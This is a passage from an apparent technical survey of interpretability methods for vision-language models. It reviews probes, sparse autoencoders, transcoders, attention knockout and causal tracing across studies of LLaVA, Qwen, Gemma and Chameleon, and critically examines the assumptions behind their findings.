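Probes can also separate errors where the image tokens lack the fact needed for the answer from errors where the tokens contain it but the model fails to use it. As the previous section described, Veikherman and colleagues derived that at least 77.5% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors are of the second kind. This lower bound depends on how much noise they added to the object and on how their classifiers behave when the evidence is missing.

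The noise replaced 30% of the variance of each pixel in the object's box, and was mild enough that a person could still name the colour. With 90% noise, the classifiers found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors. That would raise the limit to about 83%, so 30% is the more cautious choice.

The limit holds only if the classifiers find nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise covers the object. This assumption could fail because a classifier may infer the answer from other information in the tokens, which is the problem a control task tests for. If the image tokens contain "taxi" but not the colour, a classifier may infer yellow, whereas the noise obscures the taxi as well. The classifiers found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors overall. If they found nothing in only 50% of the errors where the colour was missing, the limit would be 1 − 15.6/50 = 69%, and at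 30% it would be 48%. The main finding therefore still holds if the assumption fails moderately, but not if it fails severely.

To estimate an upper limit, the team blurred everything except the object. This made the evidence only slightly easier to detect, in up to 88.8% of LLaVA's errors, so the upper limit is around 95% and is not very informative.

The study also compared its classifiers, which use only the rank of the right word at each layer, with linear probes on the averaged hidden states of the object's tokens. On LLaVA the rank classifiers reached an AUC of 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape, compared with 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83 for the linear probes. On Qwen the two were nearly equal. The linear probes needed a separate classifier for every colour, while the rank classifiers could judge a colour absent from their training data. Shape was hardest for both, perhaps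 because no single patch shows an object's outline.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers a question that the researcher already had. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, of which only a few may be active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + Σₖ fₖ · dₖ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each fₖ is the strength of one feature, and dₖ is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt state ĥ. Training minimises

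‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises active features. If training succeeds, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which a researcher identifies by looking at the pictures and words that activate it most.

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using captioned pictures so that the features would cover both image and text tokens. Each SAE represented hidden states of 4,096 numbers with about 32,000 features, of which an average of five were active at each token. Human raters found most of the sampled features easy to interpret, but only slightly easier than the model's own neurons, the units of its feed-forward networks. In later layers, more features had the same meaning for pictures as for words.

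In the paper's best-known example, the picture shows a cannon on dry land. When the team activated a feature for water at all image tokens, the model's description included a moat filled with water. The model fitted the water to the scene instead of just adding the word, which suggests that later layers treat the feature as part of the picture. This is a single example without a success rate. More systematic evidence comes from the class edits described above. The team rebuilt the edit vectors from SAE features, and versions made of only 20 features steered the model about as well as the originals. The features with positive weights responded to pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights responded to pictures of the original class.

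#### How faithful is the copy?

To check an SAE, researchers put ĥ in place of h during a run and measure how much the model suffers. A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L is the model's prediction error, measured with the hidden states replaced by zeros, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and left unchanged. Zeroing the states raises the error so much that the score makes the SAE look better than it is. For example, if the three errors were 10, 1.9 and 1, the score would be 90%, even though the SAE's reconstruction had almost doubled the model's error.

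Rajaram and colleagues therefore also ran question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly with copies at the image tokens only, and almost to chance with copies at all tokens. They attribute the larger drop to the difference between the captions the SAEs were trained on and the benchmarks' multiple-choice questions. The small drop at image tokens means less at layers 16 to 24, because the model, they report, hardly uses the image tokens there.

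Some changes in the hidden states do not show up clearly in the features. The team made tiny changes to pictures, optimised to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The resulting change in the hidden states was spread over hundreds of features that seemed unrelated to the new answer.

An SAE can reconstruct hidden states accurately and still lose information the model needs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports an example in π0.5, a robot-control model built on a vision-language model. When the researchers averaged the 50 tokens that encode the robot's next movements before applying the SAE, the SAE captured over 95% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. Averaging did not affect SmolVLA, and any harm in three other models disappeared when the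 researchers changed how they wrote the reconstruction back into the model. These were action tokens, so the numbers do not carry over to image tokens, but they show that a high reconstruction score cannot replace a test of behaviour.

#### Borrowing features from text

Labelling features is laborious, but large labelled collections already exist for text models. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reuse them for images. An SAE trained on text reconstructs ordinary image tokens poorly in early layers. Reconstruction improved with depth in Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B. The team therefore trained the projector with an extra penalty for image tokens that the text SAE could not reconstruct. The share of strongly active features whose labels matched the picture roughly tripled.

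They then checked whether a feature for an object was most active at a patch inside the object's box. With CLIP as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, this was true in only 20.1% of cases, compared with 92.7% for DINOv2. A "cat" feature at a background patch may describe a cat elsewhere in the picture. CLIP did better with larger language models but still did much worse than DINOv2. Because the extra penalty changes the projector, these results apply to the retrained models, not to LLaVA as published.

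### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a hidden state at one layer but not how the next layer produces new features from it. A transcoder takes the input x of a feed-forward network and learns to predict the network's output:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec ≈ FFN(x)

FFN is the feed-forward network. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream.

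Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google. The model turns every picture into 256 image tokens, which can all attend to one another. The training data combined text, captioned ImageNet pictures, and questions about images. Each transcoder kept 48 features active per token, and training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

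The team measured the fit by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for a transcoder no better than always predicting the average:

FVU = Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true output, ŷ is the transcoder's output and ȳ is the average of y. Transcoders trained on text and images had a lower FVU at every layer than text-only transcoders. Yang and colleagues measured each transcoder's FVU on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison does not show how badly a text-only transcoder would do on images.

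#### Building the graph

With transcoders in place, the team traced how features influence one another for a given picture and prompt. They held the attention weights and the scales of the normalisation steps at the values from that run. The path from one feature to another then becomes linear, and the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · (dₛ · J · eₜ)

aₛ is the activation of s, and J is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the position of s reaches the position of t. A feature with activation 4 and a path weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. If another contributes −0.5 and there are no more, the target's input is 1.5. Everything adds up exactly, because the graph also has nodes for the input vectors and for the transcoders' errors.

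Computing one graph took about 20 minutes on a single processor. The program removed nodes and edges with little influence, and people then manually grouped features with similar roles. The result is a circuit, a small diagram of the steps from image to answer.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what information moved from a patch to a word, but not why the word attended to that patch. Researchers who study where a model attends in a picture are often interested in that reason.

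#### Why features cost more to interpret for images

To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most. A paragraph of a few hundred words can supply hundreds of useful examples. A picture takes up 256 tokens in Gemma, but many of them show nearly the same thing, and sometimes the whole picture is no more informative than one text token. Pictures also require running the image encoder. Examining about 1,000 features from one graph took 20 processor-hours, so the team examined only the features in the graphs they had drawn.

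Image tokens also lack readable labels. The team used maps of the encoder's attention to guess which region a token represented, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. To clarify the features in a graph for a sea otter, they added 30 more pictures of sea otters. This helped, but a feature for wet fur would also respond to most of those pictures, so such a set also needs pictures of similar animals for comparison.

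#### The circuits and how the team checked them

For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", features for how planets look activated a feature that combined the appearance of Mars with its name. Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. The picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins. For a sum shown as a picture, the team found features for written digits and for groups of three objects. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared mostly from about layer 20 on.

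When shown a hand with six fingers, the model answered five. The graph contained a path from visual features for a hand to features for the number five, and the score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits. The team found no feature for six objects and suspects that the encoder does not represent the sixth finger strongly enough. But a missing feature, like a failed probe, does not prove that the information is absent. The transcoders may not have learned such a feature, or the information may be in the part of the output that they fail to reproduce. A probe trained on pictures of hands with five and six fingers could help test whether the encoder represents the difference.

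To test a circuit, the team changed features during a run. To set a feature from its activation z to a new value v, they added the difference along its decoder vector:

h′ = h + (v − z) · d

For the Mars picture, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the features they had found in the graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. This shows that the selected features can determine the answer, which the graph alone could not establish.

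The team ran these tests on the version of Gemma in which transcoders replace the feed-forward networks. They judged the results by inspection and reported no success rates. An edit that works in this version may have a different effect in the original model, and repeating the edit there would show whether it does.

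## Deleting image tokens and blocking attention

Deletion tests whether a model needs some part of its input or computation. The experimenter removes that part, asks the same question again and measures how much worse the answer gets. Ablation overwrites a hidden state with an uninformative vector, so later layers cannot use the original. Attention knockout instead blocks chosen positions from attending to others, which stops information from moving directly from those others but leaves indirect paths open.

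### What to put in a deleted token's place

Every position has to hold some vector, so deleting a token means choosing a replacement. Zero ablation writes zeros, and mean ablation writes an average over many inputs. Resample ablation copies the state from a run on another input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of text models, gives no reason to expect zeros to be neutral. In Vicuna, a zero vector stays zero after normalisation, so its query is also zero, and its attention score is 0 for itself and every earlier position. The softmax then gives all those positions equal weight. An image token at position 252 would attend equally to 253 positions, which is unlikely to resemble anything the layer learned to do there. Because the vector has no length, the first update entirely determines its direction, whereas ordinary image vectors change direction only slowly.

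An average of image vectors keeps more of the usual length. If the vectors have length r and average pairwise cosine similarity c, the average of many of them has length about r√c. With r = 40 and c = 0.25 (a made-up value), the average has length 20, which is half the usual length but still about 18 times the length of a word embedding.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only what varies across the reference inputs, so an average over image tokens from kitchen photographs would still contain information about kitchens. Resample ablation avoids artificial vectors, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice for that reason. However, it inserts information about another picture, so an experimenter has to average the results over many draws.

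Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, compared ways to replace the attention and feed-forward outputs at image positions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting from the first layer and extending to deeper ones. Averages preserved accuracy most consistently. Zeros and random noise caused larger losses straight away, especially on ScienceQA. A randomly chosen real activation sometimes did as well as the average, but its results were less stable. The team wanted to save computation, so the replacement that reduced accuracy least suited them best. For someone who wants to remove information, a smaller loss is ambiguous, because the average may disturb the layers less or may leave more information in place.

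### Deleting an object from LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues used mean ablation to find where LLaVA-1.5 holds information about an object. Before the first language layer, they replaced chosen image tokens with the average image token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

They used COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects, one of which was small (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels) and the only one of its kind. Models often guess an object from context, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor, so the team made a second version of each photograph with noise over the small object. They kept only the 4,318 photographs where the model identified the object in the original but not in the noisy version.

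The model had three tasks. In the first, it described the picture, and the object counted as found if the description named it. In the second, it answered "Is there a [object] in this image?" In the third, it answered questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 hand-picked photographs, with the reply already begun as "It is a". The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong. The token counts are averages for the first two tasks.

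| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unusually high norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Replacing random tokens had little effect, so replacement alone doesn't explain the loss. The stronger baseline used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to the score of "Yes", then replaced the tokens with the highest estimates. It had to replace 100 tokens to do about as much damage as replacing the 33 on and around the object.

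The adjacent tokens account for much of the effect. Some of them probably cover the object's edges, and CLIP has also mixed information from surrounding patches into each token. With all 33 tokens replaced, the model still answered about half of the yes/no questions correctly, even though it had failed on these photographs when noise covered the object's pixels. CLIP may already have spread information about the object to more distant tokens before the ablation, whereas the noise is added before CLIP runs.

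Earlier work on image encoders found a few background patches with very long vectors that seem to store information about the whole picture. Replacing these high-norm tokens in LLaVA did about as little damage as replacing random tokens, which suggests that the model does not rely on them to name objects. The questions were about small objects, so these tokens could still matter for judging the scene as a whole.

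The first two columns seem to rest on 39 photographs rather than 4,318, because every figure in them except the random baseline is a multiple of 1/39 (28 of 39 is 71.8%, and 20 of 39 is 51.3%). On the yes/no question, the object tokens would then lead the gradient baseline by 20 photographs to 14, which is weak evidence. The lead on the open questions is clearer. The yes/no gap was also much wider in LLaVA-Phi, a version built on a smaller language model, at 86.5% against 26.6%.

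Ablation also helped explain the number words that the logit lens returned at some background patches. Replacing the tokens at those patches did not change the description, and the number words still appeared at the same positions, so they evidently came from the language layers, not from CLIP.

### How attention knockout works

A knockout extends the causal mask. For a set T of positions that should lose access to a set S, it changes the attention scores in the chosen layers to

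s(i, j) = −∞ if i is in T and j is in S

and leaves the other scores as they were, so the blocked positions get no weight. To stop the final position in the example prompt from reading the picture, T would be position 596 and S would be positions 5 to 580.

The remaining weights still have to sum to 1, so they grow. If the blocked positions had a combined weight b, each remaining weight becomes

w′(i, j) = w(i, j) / (1 − b)

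With b = 0.05 this rescaling hardly matters. With b = 0.6 the weights on the other positions become 2.5 times as large, so the experiment amplifies all the other sources as well as removing one. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax avoids this, but the attention step then adds a smaller vector than usual.

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect because the layers around it can move the same information. Researchers therefore usually block a window of about ten layers and slide it through the model. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, tried windows of 3 to 15 layers on Llama 3.2-Vision and found the same overall pattern each time, but wider windows had larger effects. Percentages from studies with different window sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

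Blocking attention to a token removes only direct access to it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the final position in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to one stretch of the prompt at all 36 layers, then measured accuracy on 250 pairs of yes/no questions. When the question came after the image, blocking the image did not change accuracy, while blocking the question lowered it by 5.6 points. When the question came first, blocking the question barely changed accuracy, while blocking the image lowered it by 9.6 points. As a control, blocking a random stretch of text of the same size changed accuracy by less than one point in both orders.

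Part of the difference comes from the causal mask, which prevents question tokens placed before the image from attending to it. The final position therefore has to get image information from the image tokens or from the few tokens between the image and itself. Those tokens also limit what the experiment can show, because they have attended to both the question and the image and can still pass on information from both after the direct connection is blocked.

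### Two opposite findings about the route

Neo and colleagues also used knockout, on LLaVA-1.5 and the 100 photographs with open questions. They stopped the final position from attending to the tokens on and next to the object, in windows of about ten layers. The model kept all its correct answers when the block covered layers 1–10, 90% when it covered layers 11–20, 82% for layers 15–24 and 89% for layers 21–31. They concluded that the final position takes information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. Blocking its attention to all the other image tokens had the largest effect in the first ten layers, where the model kept 88% of its correct answers.

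They also tested a suggestion by Basu and colleagues (2024) that LLaVA first summarises the picture in the last row of image tokens. Cutting that row off from the rest of the image did no damage in any window, though it should have if the suggestion were right.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), studied four LLaVA models and report mainly on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, about 920 of each, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Their score is the relative change in the probability of the right answer when a window of nine layers is blocked:

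change = (p_after − p_before) / p_before

Blocking attention from the final position to the image made almost no difference, except for a slight effect on open questions about attributes. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered it the most. The probability fell by about 60% on average in layers 0–4. It fell again around layer 10, by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two, which asked for comparisons and logical judgements.

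To see what information moved in each stage, Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those over the objects mentioned in the question and all the others. The non-object tokens accounted for most of the first drop, and the object tokens for most of the second. The team concludes that general information about the image moves into the question tokens first, followed by the relevant details, and that the final position then takes the result from the question tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first stage depended less on the non-object tokens.

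The two studies contradict each other on whether the final position takes object information directly from the image tokens. Neo and colleagues find that it does. Zhang and colleagues find that it hardly uses the image tokens and gets the information through the question tokens. Both teams used the same technique on models from the same family, with windows of nearly the same size.

The two studies use different scores and different questions. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but Zhang and colleagues would record a loss of 33%. Their score can detect smaller effects, so an insensitive score doesn't explain why they found little use of the direct path. Neo and colleagues asked for the name of one object, while many of the GQA questions list the possible answers ("wood or metal?"), so the model can collect evidence at those words before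 it reaches the final position.

Neither set of knockouts can settle the question. Neo and colleagues never stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, so they did not test the path that runs from the image through the question tokens to the answer. When they stopped the final position from attending to the object tokens and their neighbors in every layer, the model still gave 67% of its correct answers, so those answers must have relied on some other route.

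Blocking one path at a time can also hide a path's importance. If the direct path and the text-mediated path can each deliver the answer alone, blocking either one does no harm, and two separate knockouts would suggest that neither matters. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can switch to the text-mediated path when the direct one is blocked. A large loss therefore shows that the remaining routes cannot fully replace the blocked one, while a small loss shows only that the model can manage without it. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) accordingly defines its knockout score as sensitivity to losing access to the image, not as a measure of how often the model uses that access in a normal run.

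### Descriptions and other long answers

A one-word answer may need less of the picture than a paragraph. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B, a model with about 76 billion parameters, to describe 80 COCO photographs while they blocked parts of its attention. GPT-4 listed the objects in the normal and the altered description and compared the lists. The score is

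F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

P is the share of objects in the altered description that also appear in the normal one, and R is the share of objects in the normal description that remain in the altered one. For a photograph with pigeons, a bagel and a plastic spoon, the altered description mentioned only a pigeon, so P was 1, R was 1/3 and F1 was 0.5. GPT-4 matches objects imperfectly, and even a description that has lost almost nothing scores only about 0.8.

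When the generated words could not attend to the image at any layer, F1 was 0.4. The descriptions still named the main objects but lost details such as the bagel, so the question tokens must have supplied a rough version of the picture, even with a prompt as general as "describe the image". When the question tokens could not attend to the image but the generated words could, F1 fell to zero.

Kaduri and colleagues take the score of zero as evidence that the question tokens are essential as a summary of the image. The altered answers, in which the model apologised and wrote that it could not describe images, also suggest another explanation. Question tokens that have never attended to an image may lead the model to respond as though the prompt contained none. In that case, the score is weak evidence of how much detail those tokens normally carry.

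In InternVL2-76B, the transfer was concentrated in layers 20–40, about a quarter of the total. With access to the image only in those layers, the model's F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to that of the unaltered model. The transfer was less concentrated in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where most of it occurred in layers 4–20, about half of the total. For almost 73% of objects, attention from the generated words in InternVL2's middle layers peaked on the object or within one token of it.

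The team then tested how much of the image the model needs to answer later questions. They kept the question tokens from the description prompt, the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, or both, and asked yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark of visual perception. With all image tokens, accuracy was 84.8%. The question tokens alone gave 61.0% and the top image tokens alone gave 62.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Together they gave 77.2%. The two sources are partly complementary, and testing either alone understates its contribution.

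#### Scoring an answer of many words

Saporita and colleagues extended the probability measure used by Zhang and colleagues to long answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes multiply. If a knockout lowers each of 125 token probabilities by 5%, the product falls by 99.84%, and almost any intervention looks catastrophic. They therefore take the L-th root, where L is the number of tokens:

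Δ = (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

Here p is the answer's normal probability and p̂ is its probability under the knockout. In the example, Δ is −5%, whatever the length. However, the formula spreads a local effect over the whole answer. If one word in a ten-token caption falls to a hundredth of its probability and the rest stay the same, Δ is −37%, but in a 100-token caption it would be only −4.5%.

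The team applied this method to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using windows of nine layers. In LLaVA, image information reached the question tokens in two stages, as Zhang and colleagues had found. In the other two models, it reached them in one stage, which started at the first cross-attention layers in Llama and only in the middle layers in Qwen.

After this transfer, blocking the final position from the image still substantially hurt the models' performance when they wrote captions or read text in photographs. This was true even of LLaVA-1.5-13B, in which Zhang and colleagues had found almost no direct reading on GQA. Direct reading therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, although this does not explain why Neo and colleagues saw it on simple naming questions. For questions about charts, the models first wrote out their reasoning. Once that reasoning was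 in the prompt, Llama and Qwen hardly needed the image for the final answer.

Saporita and colleagues also measured the effect on single words in LLaVA's captions. Blocking text tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of "another" by 70% and "a" by 10%. The probability of "food" fell by only 1%, probably because it usually followed a phrase such as "a plate of". A knockout can therefore make a content word look independent of the image when earlier words, generated using the image, already determine it.

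### One position that carries the picture

In LLaVA, information passes from the image to the text through many tokens. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3, much of it instead passes through the end-of-image token, which follows the last image token. These models were trained on images and text together from the start and can generate both.

The team ran two knockouts on 2,000 examples per benchmark. One blocked the text from attending to the end-of-image token, and the other blocked it from attending to any of the image tokens before that one. The table gives results for question answering (VQAv2) and captioning (COCO), and higher scores are better.

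| Model | Benchmark | Normal | End-of-image token blocked | All image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | VQAv2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | COCO | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | VQAv2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | COCO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VQAv2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | COCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking attention to the end-of-image token did more damage than blocking attention to all the image tokens. This can happen because the end-of-image token can still attend to the image tokens when they are blocked, and pass on their information. The pattern is weaker in Emu3, where blocking the image tokens did more damage on VQAv2.

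Chameleon's text tokens attend strongly to the 32nd image token and the last image token as well as to the end-of-image token, so high attention alone would not have identified the end-of-image token. To see what these positions contain, Serra and colleagues took the hidden state at each position for many ImageNet pictures, found its 30 nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same class. In Chameleon-7B, the share rose above 40% for the end-of-image token but stayed near zero for the other two positions, which hold no recognisable information about what the picture shows.

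The narrow gate depends on how the model was trained and is not fixed by its design. When the team continued training with the end-of-image token blocked, performance without that token rose almost to the normal level. With ordinary training, the models still depended on it. Because further training can teach a model to use the other image tokens instead, a knockout result for one trained version may not hold for the next.

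### Replacing the image's computations layer by layer

Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of each layer's internal projections at image positions, including the keys and values, with averages from 100 examples. They did not block attention or overwrite hidden states. Text tokens that attend to the image in a layer edited this way receive only average content, not information about the particular picture. But the image tokens' hidden states pass through the layer with the same average added to each, so a later layer can still use the information in them.

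They ran this in two directions. The forward sweep replaced the computations from the first layer up to layer L to test how late the transfer can start. The backward sweep replaced them from layer L to the end to test how early the transfer is complete. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, accuracy often held up when a sweep covered many early or many late layers, but fell sharply once it reached the middle layers, roughly 14–21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Replacing the same computations at text positions lowered accuracy at almost any depth.

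The tolerance of the early layers seems to conflict with the 60% loss that Zhang and colleagues measured in layers 0–4 of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The type of deletion may explain part of the difference. A knockout removes everything the text would have received from the image, including what all images have in common, whereas an average keeps that common part. If the early layers mainly supply the common part, only the knockout would do damage. The models and scores also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

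Chowdhury and colleagues used the sweeps to save computation. For each benchmark, they found the longest run of early layers and the longest run of late layers that the model could skip while keeping 97% of its accuracy on 100 validation examples, then skipped both. Across four models, this removed 55% of the computation and kept about 94% of the accuracy.

Deletions that pass a test separately can still do harm together. With a looser threshold of 95%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the full POPE test set fell from 87.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing on yes/no questions. The early and late layers had each passed the validation test alone, and the team then removed them together. Each group had probably made up for the absence of the other, although a bad choice may also have passed because the validation set had only 100 examples.

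*The Hydra Effect* describes a related effect in text-only language models, called self-repair. When researchers remove one layer's contribution, later layers partly compensate, so the measured loss understates what the removed layer normally does. Removing parts in pairs as well as one at a time can reveal this kind of overlap, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B already form 496 pairs.

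## Corrupting the image and restoring activations

Deleting a state shows how much worse a model does without it. In causal tracing, the experimenter instead corrupts the image until the model answers wrongly, then restores one internal state to the value it had with the intact image and checks whether the right answer returns.

### The three runs

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" The clean run uses the intact photograph, and the experimenter stores the model's internal vectors. The corrupted run uses the same question with a corrupted photograph, for example one full of noise. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that a hook overwrites h(i, l) at one position and layer with the stored clean vector, so all later layers compute from a mix of clean and corrupted vectors. To test what one attention or feed-forward step contributes,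 the experimenter can restore only its output, a(i, l) or f(i, l).

A common measure of each run is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one:

Δ = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer)

| Run | Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1 |
| Restored | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The total effect (TE) is the damage done by the corruption, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part that the restored state repairs:

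TE = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted) = 3 − (−1) = 4

IE = Δ(restored) − Δ(corrupted) = 1 − (−1) = 2

The restoration score is IE / TE, which is 50% here. The answer flipped back to "yes" although the patch closed only half of the gap. A negative indirect effect means the restored state pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

Many studies compute the score from probabilities instead. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability in this example, "yes" has 95%, 27% and 73% in the three runs, and the same patch scores 68%. Using probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023) give an example from GPT-2 small, a text model, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One attention head lowers the logit of the right name, but the corruption had already cut that name's average probability to 0.03, so restoring the head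 could not lower it by more than 0.03. The head stood out when they used logit differences.

### An early attempt on BLIP

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT models process facts. They added noise to the words that named the subject of a sentence. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, which predates LLaVA. BLIP's question encoder reads the image through cross-attention, and a separate decoder then writes a one-word answer.

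The team corrupted all 577 image vectors with random noise and asked about colours, the kind of question BLIP answered best. They tried noise levels from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because weak noise left little to repair and very strong noise made repair impossible. Across 200 examples, restoring a state had a clear effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three of the decoder's 12.

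Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until the end, or that the final layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones. The set-up suggests a third explanation. The corrupted image stays available to the cross-attention layers, so a state restored early mixes with noise in every layer that follows. A state restored at the last layer has no later layers in which to mix with noise, regardless of what the earlier layers do.

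### Corrupting the question instead

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture. Restoring feed-forward or attention outputs did not bring the answer back, even across ten layers at once. Studies of text models usually corrupt fewer than five tokens, which leaves much less to repair.

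They therefore kept the picture unchanged and altered the question, a method they call MultimodalCausalTrace. It uses VQA-Constraints, their set of 9,700 factual questions about photographs. GPT-4 marked the words in each question that refer to something in the picture, and people checked the result. These words are the visual constraint, a condition that the answer has to meet. For a photograph of the Space Needle, the clean question is "Which city is this building located in?" and the corrupted question replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". This lowers the probability of "Seattle", and they then copy outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones raise it.

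The strongest effects came from feed-forward layers 1–4, at the words of the visual constraint. When the same team traced a text-only Vicuna-7B on text versions of such questions, the effects were in layers 4–7. Restoring one layer was enough to produce an effect in LLaVA, though a window of three gave more consistent results. Vicuna needed a window of five. Some questions also had a constraint in the text, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?" For these, the team had to restore at least six layers together, and the effects at the text constraint extended into the middle layers.

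Basu and colleagues take a larger window as a sign that the model draws on more of its stored knowledge, but it may also result from restoring layers together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of feed-forward layers with the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. The peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times higher for the windows, and the single layers showed only a weak peak. Restoring a window keeps corrupted information from flowing in between its layers, and layers can also have an effect together that none has alone. A high score for layers 2–4 therefore applies to the group and is not evidence about layer 3 in particular.

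This experiment is also limited in what it can show about images, because the picture is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. A restored state can bring back the phrase "this building" and let the rest of the model use the intact picture, so the early layers may be where the model works out what the question refers to. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of how models store facts about people, corrupts the picture instead, swapping one person's photograph for another's and asking "Where does this person live?" The feed-forward effects then peaked at the image tokens in middle layers. When the question named the person and the experimenters swapped the name, the effects peaked at the name in early layers.

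Basu and colleagues also tested their result by editing the model. At one early layer, they changed the feed-forward matrix W so that it maps the vector k, recorded at the last word of the constraint, to an output z\* that makes the right answer likely:

minimise ‖W · k − z\*‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the old matrix, and the second term keeps the change small. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when the questions were rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Edits to middle and late layers also worked to some extent, though less well, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

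### Pairs of similar pictures

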